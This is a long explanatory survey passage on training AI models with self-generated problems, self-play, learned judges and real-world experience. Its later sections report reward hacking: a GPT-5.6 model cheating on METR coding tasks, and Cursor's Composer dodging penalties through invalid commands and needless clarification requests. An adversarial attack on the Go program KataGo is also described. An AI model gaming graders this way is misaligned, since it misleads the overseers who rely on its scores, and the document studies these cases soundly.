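### A fixed judge or one that changes

A judge that learns alongside the model can improve with it, but it can also adopt the model's mistakes. Sick and colleagues varied how quickly their teacher followed the student:

| Share of the distance to the student that the teacher moved at each step | MMLU accuracy |
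|---|---|
| 100% | 38.1% |
| 20% | 44.2% |
| 5% | 47.7% |
| 1% | 45.2% |

A teacher that copied the student immediately barely improved on the original 37.5%. Sick and colleagues attribute this to errors from a single noisy batch, which go straight into the next targets. A slower teacher averages such errors out. The slowest teacher did worse than the 5% version, partly because the researchers tested the teacher itself, which had taken on less of what the student learned. They did not test a teacher that never changed.

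Majority voting has the same trade-off. If a developer collected the votes once and 70% were correct, the share would stay at 70% throughout training. If the model votes again at each step, the votes can become more accurate, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, or less accurate, as in Wang and colleagues' runs. Collecting the votes only once would prevent that decline, but it would also rule out any improvement.

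A limited number of true answers can correct a changing judge. Wang and colleagues looked for the questions where a true answer would change training most. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right. Majority voting gives the wrong attempts a weight of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. Using the true answer instead gives the right attempts +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. If none of the eight attempts is right, using the true answer sets all the weights to zero, which stops training from reinforcing the wrong answer but leaves no correct attempt to reinforce.

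Wang and colleagues found that training improved most when they supplied true answers to the questions where those answers would change the weights most, compared with the other selection methods they tried. Supplying true answers to randomly chosen questions did not prevent collapse. Finding the most useful questions requires knowing their answers, so the researchers trained small classifiers to estimate which votes were unreliable and which corrections would matter. With true answers for 20% of the questions, this method consistently beat majority voting alone and closed much of the gap to training with every true answer.

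## Experiments in which the model sets its own problems

In most of the experiments so far, people wrote the questions. A model learns less from a fixed set of questions as it improves, so several research groups have had models write their own. One role, the proposer, writes a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it. Training improves both, so the problems should become harder as the solver improves.

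A model that sets its own problems is doing a form of self-play without fixed rules. The proposer has to write a problem that makes sense, has an answer and is worth solving, and something else still has to determine whether the solver got it right.

### Rewards for problems of middling difficulty

A proposer that earned a reward whenever the solver succeeded would write trivial problems. If it earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it would write impossible ones. Most methods therefore use the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, give the proposer the reward

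r = 1 − s if s is strictly between 0 and 1, and r = 0 otherwise

On paper, the highest reward goes to problems that the solver almost never gets right. In practice, such problems usually produce no correct attempt and earn nothing. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is about 0.07 when p is 1%. It peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, and falls to 0.10 when p is 90%. R-Zero, another method from 2025, uses

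r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

which peaks at a solve rate of 50%, where a pass or fail verdict carries the most information. Neither formula considers what a problem is about, so a pointless problem of the right difficulty earns as much as a useful one.

### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the verdicts

In Absolute Zero, a single language model plays both roles, using short Python programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The system accepts the task if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice. The solver then has to fill in a missing part:

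| What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The program and the input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| The program and the output | An input that produces that output | Runs the program on the new input |
| Some inputs with their outputs, and a description | A program that fits them | Runs the new program, including on inputs that the solver did not see |

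Working backwards from a program's output can take a lot of insight, even though running the program takes none. The proposer can therefore set problems harder than any it could reliably solve. Python checks the answers independently of the model, so the loop is open.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores on three programming tests and six mathematics tests, before and after training.

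| Starting model | Programming, before | Programming, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The average of the two scores rose from 40.2 to 50.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best comparable model trained on problems from people reached 48.6. The gains in mathematics are the most striking, because the model practised only on programs. Models that other researchers had trained on human-written programming problems improved in mathematics by an average of 0.65 points.

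Some of that gain may come from abilities the Qwen models already had from pretraining. In earlier work, random rewards also raised a Qwen model's mathematics score. Llama gained much less than Qwen in the current experiment. "Zero data" means that people supplied no problems or answers for this stage of training. The models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested whether the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models had learned to solve problems they could not solve before training. The trained models did better than the originals with a few attempts per problem, but worse with many. This pattern suggests sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, although the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant.

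Chae and colleagues also found that the proposer's problems became harder during training, as intended. Replacing the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a 50% solve rate lowered final accuracy by 2%.

### R-Zero: the solver's votes supply the verdicts

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses questions in ordinary language, for which no program can compute the answer. It replaces the verifier with a majority vote among the solver's attempts, and the solve rate is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The proposer loses some of its reward if a question's wording closely resembles others in the batch. The solver then trains on the questions where about half its attempts gave the most common answer.

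The model's own outputs are the only basis for marking answers right or wrong. The proposer can also earn the same reward for a faulty question as for a hard one. If a question omits a number that the solver needs, and half the attempts happen to assume the same value, the proposer receives the full reward.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with both methods. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

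| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | After R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 46.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.3 | 52.7 | 54.7 |

R-Zero did better despite its less reliable verdicts, probably because its solver practised on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero's practised on programs.

In a longer run that went badly, Wang and colleagues continued R-Zero for 15 rounds with the smaller model. They tested it on 500 separate problems, using a strict rule for matching answers.

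| Round | Accuracy with one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the last round, the model was less accurate and solved fewer problems when given eight attempts at each. Training on votes can collapse even when people write the questions, and a supply of new questions did not prevent it here. Wang and colleagues report a similar rise and decline in all six methods they ran for 15 rounds. These included Absolute Zero, so exact verdicts may not be enough to prevent the decline either.

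### Measuring what a new round adds

Wang and colleagues looked for a warning that appears before accuracy falls. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well this small model predicts the next round's text. If ℓ(D) is its average loss per token on a dataset D, the learnable information gain of round t is

Cₜ = ℓ(Dₜ) − ℓ(Dₜ₋₁)

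where the small model has trained on Dₜ₋₁. A positive value means that the new text contains patterns that the previous round lacked. If the small model matched the previous round's distribution Pₜ₋₁ exactly, the gain would be

Cₜ = KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) + H(Pₜ) − H(Pₜ₋₁)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The other two give the change in entropy.

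A gain of zero can therefore occur because the rounds are identical or because the text has changed while losing variety, and either is a reason to stop training. In the second case, suppose one round contains two types of problem in equal numbers and the next contains only one of them. The divergence is 1 bit, the entropy falls by 1 bit, and the gain is zero.

A high gain is harder to interpret. Random symbols would also be difficult for the small model to predict, so they would score well even though they contain nothing to learn. Despite its name, this measure does not exclude such noise as epiplexity does.

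In the long R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Wang and colleagues used this drop as a signal to stop, and gave more weight to unfamiliar examples within each round. The table shows what each change contributed for Qwen3-4B-Base, again averaged over the mathematics tests.

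| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 50.2 |
| More weight on unfamiliar examples | 51.3 |
| Early stopping | 52.5 |
| Both | 53.6 |
| Both, then further training on outside data | 55.7 |

Early stopping helped more than the new weights, but it limits the damage and doesn't keep the loop going. After the loop stopped, further improvement came from outside data.

Liu and colleagues argue that each round must offer more learnable structure than the last, and they propose three ways to keep a loop going. First, improvements in the solver should be used to improve the proposer and the judge. For example, the stronger solver could write a solution, from which a problem would then be derived. Second, the model should grow or spend more computation on each answer, because a model of fixed size can absorb only a limited amount of structure. Third, the system should look for outside information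 that suits its current ability. They consider a better reward formula insufficient, citing earlier failures such as Absolute Zero's proposer, which tended to write trivial programs that returned their input.

### Steering the proposer towards unsolved problems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that long runs stall because the proposer gradually learns to write artificially complicated problems. The complication gives the problems the right solve rate but teaches the solver little. The researchers' method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a guide that scores the quality of each problem.

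They tested it on 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses. All three roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that had already trained extensively on Lean. Each round has the same steps:

1. The proposer sees each target problem that the solver has never solved, and writes a simpler problem that might help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
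3. The guide, which does not change during training, scores each new problem against its target.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of 50% or less, and the proposer trains on its reward.

The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers:

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, except that it is zero for problems that the solver never solved and for the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and unnecessary assumptions as 0 or 1. Its score is

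R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero, and any problem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero automatically. For example, a problem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary assumptions scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, R_solve is 0.75 and the reward is 4.5, which the researchers then rescale within the batch.

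After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times as large, did with four attempts at each problem. The comparison favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. A problem counted as solved if any of those attempts had worked. The result shows that the method can work through a fixed list of hard problems, but not that the small model would do better than the larger one on new problems.

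Bailey and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. They fitted curves to both runs and estimated that self-play would eventually solve 7% more. They also looked at the 1,346 targets that ordinary training had not solved after 4 million attempts. Self-play had solved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts, twice as many of them as ordinary training solved in total.

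The researchers then removed or froze parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Result on the target problems |
|---|---|
| Full method | Best; estimated limit 67.1% |
| No guide | Estimated limit 65.5% |
| Proposer not trained | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than without the guide |
| Proposer doesn't see the targets, and no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

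Without the guide, over 80% of the proposer's problems ended in a conclusion of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. You can prove such a statement by proving any one part, so adding parts makes it look more complicated without making it deeper. This version produced far more solvable problems than the full method, but they helped less.

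The guide nevertheless had little effect on the final score. The estimated limits with and without it differ by 1.6 points, and the estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data points are fitted. The targets mattered much more. Removing only the guide left most of the benefit of self-play, but removing the targets as well eliminated it.

Those targets came from outside the loop. People had written most of the original problems, other software had translated them into Lean, and a larger model, GPT-5 mini, had removed statements it judged impossible to prove. During a long trial run, the researchers also read the proposer's problems, identified their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. They trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to give its scores in the right format. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide will not be enough for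 the hardest problems, because the most useful intermediate steps will change as the solver improves.

The solver's answers have to stay varied too. With another common training algorithm, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem, so it solved most problems either always or never. The proposer then earned almost no reward and stopped learning, and self-play was no better than that algorithm alone.

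Human examples can also widen the range of problems that a model writes. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write sets of 1,000 requests and measured the effective number of different kinds in each set. Without examples, the number was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. Drawing examples from a whole dataset raised it to 29.1. They also found that most self-play studies concern fields with a verifier, such as mathematics and programming, so there is much less evidence about writing or scientific research.

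### When new conjectures lead to more proofs

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out conditions under which a theorem proposer and a prover could keep expanding what the prover can do. They represent all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of the kind under study would succeed on both at nearly the same rate. The proposer takes random steps from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems reached this way.

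The crucial condition is that the network has no bottlenecks. For any finite set of theorems A, let deg(A) be the total number of links at its members, counted theorem by theorem, and let ∂A be the links that lead out of the set. There must be a constant κ such that

deg(A) ≤ κ |∂A|

Suppose every theorem has d links. The theorems in A then have at least d|A|/κ links to theorems outside A. Each outside theorem can receive at most d of these links, so at least |A|/κ new theorems are one step away. If κ is 10 and the prover masters all of them, its collection grows by at least 10% a round, or more than 13,000-fold in 100 rounds. If the theorems lay along a line, a prover that started with one theorem would gain only two a round and have 201 after 100 rounds.

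Chen and Li prove exponential growth under this condition and further assumptions about how well a prover generalises from its training examples. They do not show that real mathematics meets the condition. A major theorem may require an idea that no chain of small steps from known results would reveal, in which case the proposer would not reach that theorem.

The number of theorems is also a poor measure of progress, since a prover could add endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover knows. A collection spread over several areas of mathematics has more of these nearby theorems than an equally large collection in one area. They suggest a proposer that favours this kind of spread, which addresses the same weakness that Bailey and colleagues' guide does.

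### Starting from random parameters

The proposers and solvers in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Self-Guided Self-Play began as pretrained models. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* describes a system that starts, like AlphaZero, from random parameters. A generator writes short programs for a universal machine, which can in principle carry out any computation. The programming language has so few rules that every string of instructions is a valid program. The machine runs each program on random input and outputs a sequence of bytes, and a learner trains to predict each next byte.

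The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by inserting random bytes. They instead chose a reward that depends on what the learner has managed to learn. Let θₑ be the learner's parameters in round e, and let δθ be the difference between its parameters halfway through training so far and its parameters now. For a program with output y, the reward is

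r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ δθ⟩|

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient, the direction in which the learner's loss on y rises fastest, and P adjusts the scale of each parameter. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose the learner has two parameters and the scaled change P ⊙ δθ is (3, 0). An output the learner has already mastered might have a gradient of (0.01, 0) and receive a reward of 0.03. Random bytes might have a large gradient in an unrelated direction, such as (0, 2), and receive no reward. An output that extends what the learner recently learned might have a gradient of (1, 1) and receive a reward of 3. The researchers found this formula by trying several rewards at small scale, so it also reflects human choices.

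They tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code without training it on any of them. Its loss on each type of data fell with the computing power C according to

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is the level that the loss approaches. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the compute removed about a quarter of the remaining gap between the loss and E. Published exponents for models that trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. A similar or higher exponent doesn't mean that the learner predicts text as well, because its loss approaches a higher floor.

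Much of the benefit came from adapting the programs to the learner. When the researchers drew programs at random from the same language, the loss fell much more slowly. Among 164 million random programs, they found some that printed arithmetic sequences, but none that printed geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic ones. The trained generator had found all of these by round 512. Later versions of the generator also produced data with higher epiplexity, and new learners trained on it predicted natural data better.

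Natural data influenced the experiment indirectly, because the researchers chose the settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that gave the lowest loss on web text and DNA. They describe this as limited leakage, since no model trained on that data, but it means the scaling results for text and DNA are not fully independent tests. All the models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, far fewer than a practical language model.

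The programs can teach a model that sequences often repeat, count upwards or contain smaller patterns inside larger ones. These habits help with many kinds of data. After training, the learner could work out from examples in its input how to reverse a string or add numbers. But nothing in the programs depends on the name of France's capital or the boiling point of ethanol, so no amount of computation on them can reveal either. The researchers separate the two kinds of knowledge in a formula for the loss:

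L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, and D_u is the amount of general structure. Self-play increases only D_u. The term with D_c stays fixed until the model is trained on real data, which would explain the higher floor.

Learning general patterns first can make that later training faster. In one test, a model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison doesn't include the computation used for self-play.

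### Gaps in the play of superhuman Go programs

Self-play can leave weaknesses even in Go, which has exact rules and an endless supply of games. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. They kept KataGo fixed and rewarded the new program for winning. The new program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

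The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

The rules would have scored these games correctly, but KataGo had rarely played any like them, which is the failure of coverage that Schaul warned about. It trained against a version of itself, and nothing in training led that opponent to try a trick that neither side had learned.

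KataGo's developers later added examples of the trick to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring trick, so the programs had learned to resist particular examples of it but not the trick in general.

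A model that both writes and solves its own problems, as in Absolute Zero, could have the same weaknesses in both roles and never write the problems that would reveal them.

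## Data from acting in software, with users and in laboratories

Working with real programs, customers or experiments can expose weaknesses in a model that the problems it generates for itself do not reveal. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose making this kind of experience the main source of training data. AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, would learn by observing the results of their actions. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from developers' descriptions of their own systems, and outsiders can rarely check these descriptions.

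### Learning from consequences

David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that an improving agent soon outgrows any fixed method of generating data. An agent that learns by acting can keep attempting harder tasks, so its data can improve along with it.

Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it measures what an action led to. For example, someone who eats a cake can report that a strange recipe worked, whereas an expert who rates recipes by reading them can reward only those that look good on paper. Their other examples of grounded rewards include heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material.

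No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests that a separate neural network could combine several into a reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would later say how satisfied they were, and the system would use that to correct the formula, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of automatic learning.

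In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI may resemble MuZero more than language models, but he strongly disagrees that anyone already knows how to make such a system follow instructions or care about people. For instance, an agent rewarded for a user's approval could get more reward by pressuring the user than by helping. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice and correct bad rewards over time, but admit this does not guarantee success.

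Another objection is that rewards leave out much of how people learn. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 blog post, points out that people learn a great deal from one another through language. A colleague who explains why an experiment failed conveys more than a low score would. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake".

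### How delay limits learning

Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience is slow to gather. A new drug, for example, needs real-world trials however quickly an AI designs it. They suggest that this delay may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

An agent running tests one after another could complete about 525,000 one-minute tests a year, but only 26 two-week experiments. Running 1,000 two-week experiments at once would produce 26,000 results a year, but the agent could still use results to plan new experiments only 26 times. Parallel experiments therefore help most when the agent can list the promising options in advance.

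The slowest step limits how often the model can improve. If retraining takes five hours, one-minute tests can supply plenty of results for each update, but the model can improve at most about 1,750 times a year.

| Source of data | What gives the verdict | Typical delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software environment | An automatic grader | Seconds to hours | The agent passes without doing the task |
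| User session | What the user does next | Minutes to hours | Users accept work that is wrong |
| AI research record | The result of the experiment | Minutes to weeks | A result on a small model fails to hold for a large one |
| Learned simulator | A model's prediction | As fast as the computer runs | The prediction is wrong |
| Laboratory | A measurement | Hours to years | The instrument errs, or measures the wrong thing |

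### Software built for practice

A training environment is software in which an agent can practise. It might be a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a copy of a holiday-rental website. Each task has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a grader that scores the result.

Such practice is now a large part of how developers improve their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from training after pretraining.

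For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people who build or use these environments. Their main worry was reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find the official fix in a later version of the code left in the repository. Graders usually needed many revisions before they were hard to cheat.

Tasks also have to suit the model's ability. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested replacing a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore have to keep buying or building harder tasks.

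Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program, costs around $300,000.

The computing needed to train on a task can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. One training run then costs

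64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480 per task

If developers reuse the task in five runs, the total is $2,400 at $15 per million tokens, and proportionally less at a lower price. Mechanize concludes that cheap, badly made tasks are a false economy, but it sells training environments and so benefits from that conclusion.

Barber and Denain's interviewees found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried that contractors would have language models write the tasks.

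### Environments that models write

Some researchers have models write the tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Scale-SWE in which one agent sets up the software, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In another system, CLI-Gym, agents create tasks by breaking working software, which is usually easier than repairing it.

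In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models create whole desktop applications. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 planned each application's functions, designed several layouts and wrote the code. Another model, Seed 2.1 Pro, tried out the functions with a mouse and keyboard and reported failures to the coding agents for repair. Each application went through at most three versions, and the tests stayed the same throughout.

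This produced 182 applications, which passed 91.5% of their tests on average. The researchers then built practice tasks only from functions that had worked in testing, so that a broken button would not make a task impossible.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on recorded sessions from these invented applications. They then tested it on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, none of which had appeared in its training. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts from 41.4% to 57.0%.

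The models that built and tested the applications were stronger than the model that trained on them. On the same OSWorld tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.3% and Seed 2.1 Pro scored 79.5%. The experiment shows that strong models can build useful practice software for a weaker one, but not that GPT-5.5 could improve by practising in software it wrote itself.

Model-written environments can be very cheap. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four methods of generating command-line tasks at a difficulty that suits the current model. Each method used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, each environment costs about 40 cents, compared with hundreds of dollars for a task from a human expert. But model-written environments are not equivalent to expert-written tasks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are useless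 because people had AI write them carelessly and left them full of bugs.

### How cheating distorts a score

A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much exploitable tasks can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

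The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
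| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

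METR was only testing the model, but training environments use the same kinds of task and grader. If the grader missed the cheating, as in the last row, training would reward it, and a developer who looked only at the score could mistake the result for rapid improvement. METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, which would also make the problem hard to estimate in advance.

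### Training on what users do

Users bring problems that no developer thought of, and they respond to the results. The best-documented case is Composer, a programming model from the software company Cursor. The company's own researchers, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describe it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and converts the users' reactions into rewards. Users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour. After updating the model, Cursor runs tests to catch any serious decline, then releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

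Jackson and colleagues prefer real users because simulated ones behave differently. Simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person directing the work, but even a simulated computer can be unconvincing. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Cursor engineer says the model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment.

Cursor tested the method by giving some users the updated model and others the old one. With the update, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the company reports them without margins of error. The first two measure what users did, which is only a rough guide to whether the code was correct, because a programmer can keep an edit that contains an unnoticed bug.

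The model exploited this system too. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model therefore learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Later, the model began asking users to clarify their requests when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward.

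Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect, because people with work to finish will complain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Staff still had to diagnose both problems and rewrite the reward, so the loop depended on their judgement as well as on users' reactions. Cursor had also built Composer on an existing open-source model, which supplied much of its initial ability.

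Feedback will probably become slower as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on an agent every few hours or less often. Each reaction would then contain more information, because the user would be judging finished work.

### Records of AI research

When an AI agent does research, it can leave a complete record of what it tried, the code it wrote and what happened. The record would include failed experiments, which people rarely publish. A future model could train on these records to learn which ideas are worth testing.

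*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from developers that suggest such records are growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Both companies were describing their own systems, and their figures don't measure what a model gains from training on the records.

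An experiment's result is more objective than a user's reaction, but it may apply only at the scale tested. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 in the largest. An agent that learned only from quick tests on small models could therefore overlook ideas that matter most in large ones. Testing those ideas at full scale takes longer and costs far more.

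### Learned simulators

One way to avoid slow feedback is to train a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, and let the agent practise on the predictions. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant that, before recommending a gym, predicts how the recommendation would affect the user's sleep and heart rate.

In *Software²*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the researcher Minqi Jiang imagined a web assistant that trains largely on simulated web pages, while its experience on the real web keeps the simulation up to date. The system would search for the simulated tasks the assistant could learn most from. Jiang warned that many of these tasks would be irrelevant to anything people want. Restricting the search to realistic tasks would avoid this, but could also exclude odd tasks that prepare the assistant for harder ones.

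A world model can predict the results of actions as fast as the computer can run, but its predictions rest only on what it learned from its training data. Even if it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of predicting 200 steps without a mistake, assuming its errors are independent. An agent trained in the simulation may also learn to exploit these errors, since a mistaken prediction of success earns the same reward as a correct one. Regularly checking the predictions against reality can correct this, but brings back some of the delay that the simulation was meant to avoid.

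### Automated laboratories

An agent that controls laboratory equipment can obtain facts that nobody has recorded. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could operate a robotic arm to run experiments in materials science or medicine and learn from the results. This suggestion is a proposal, so it provides no evidence yet of how much a general model would improve.

A measurement does not depend on what the model believes, which makes it strong evidence against a mistaken theory. It can still mislead if a sample is contaminated or an instrument is badly calibrated. It may also capture only part of the goal. An agent rewarded for strength could find a material that is very strong but too expensive to make, or one that weakens after a year outdoors.

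Automation can remove the time that people spend preparing samples and reading results, but some experiments would remain slow even in a laboratory that ran around the clock, because cells take time to grow and materials take time to age.

### Whether a shortage of data will slow recursive improvement

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement among forecasters about how much these delays matter. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to automate its own research first, since software is easy to test and the experts already work at the AI companies. The AI systems doing this research could then find a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas the driverless-car company Waymo needed vastly more data, so algorithms much better than today's must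 be possible.

Davidson thinks such an algorithm could develop mostly through digital tasks. A system that quickly learned skills as different as law, computer games and drug prediction would probably have learned how to learn. It might then need only a small sample of human examples to confirm that it could learn physical work too. If a lack of data turned out to be the obstacle, he expects companies would pay to overcome it.

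Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that more efficient learning does not help when the data doesn't exist. AI research itself relies on skills that people learn on the job, such as choosing promising experiments and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, and some depends on studies nobody has done.

Companies could start recording it, but Reed expects that to take time. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered an AI's questions, he thinks this would have to go on for months before training could begin. He expects the first attempt to fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use the new kind of data. Many such setbacks could add several years.

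Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI developers, and says that a shortage of experts already limits his work. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, his company needs people skilled at writing such attacks, and there are few of them. He warns that rushing the work produces "slop". The founder who told Barber and Denain that experts were easy to find may have been thinking of more common skills. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further and expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

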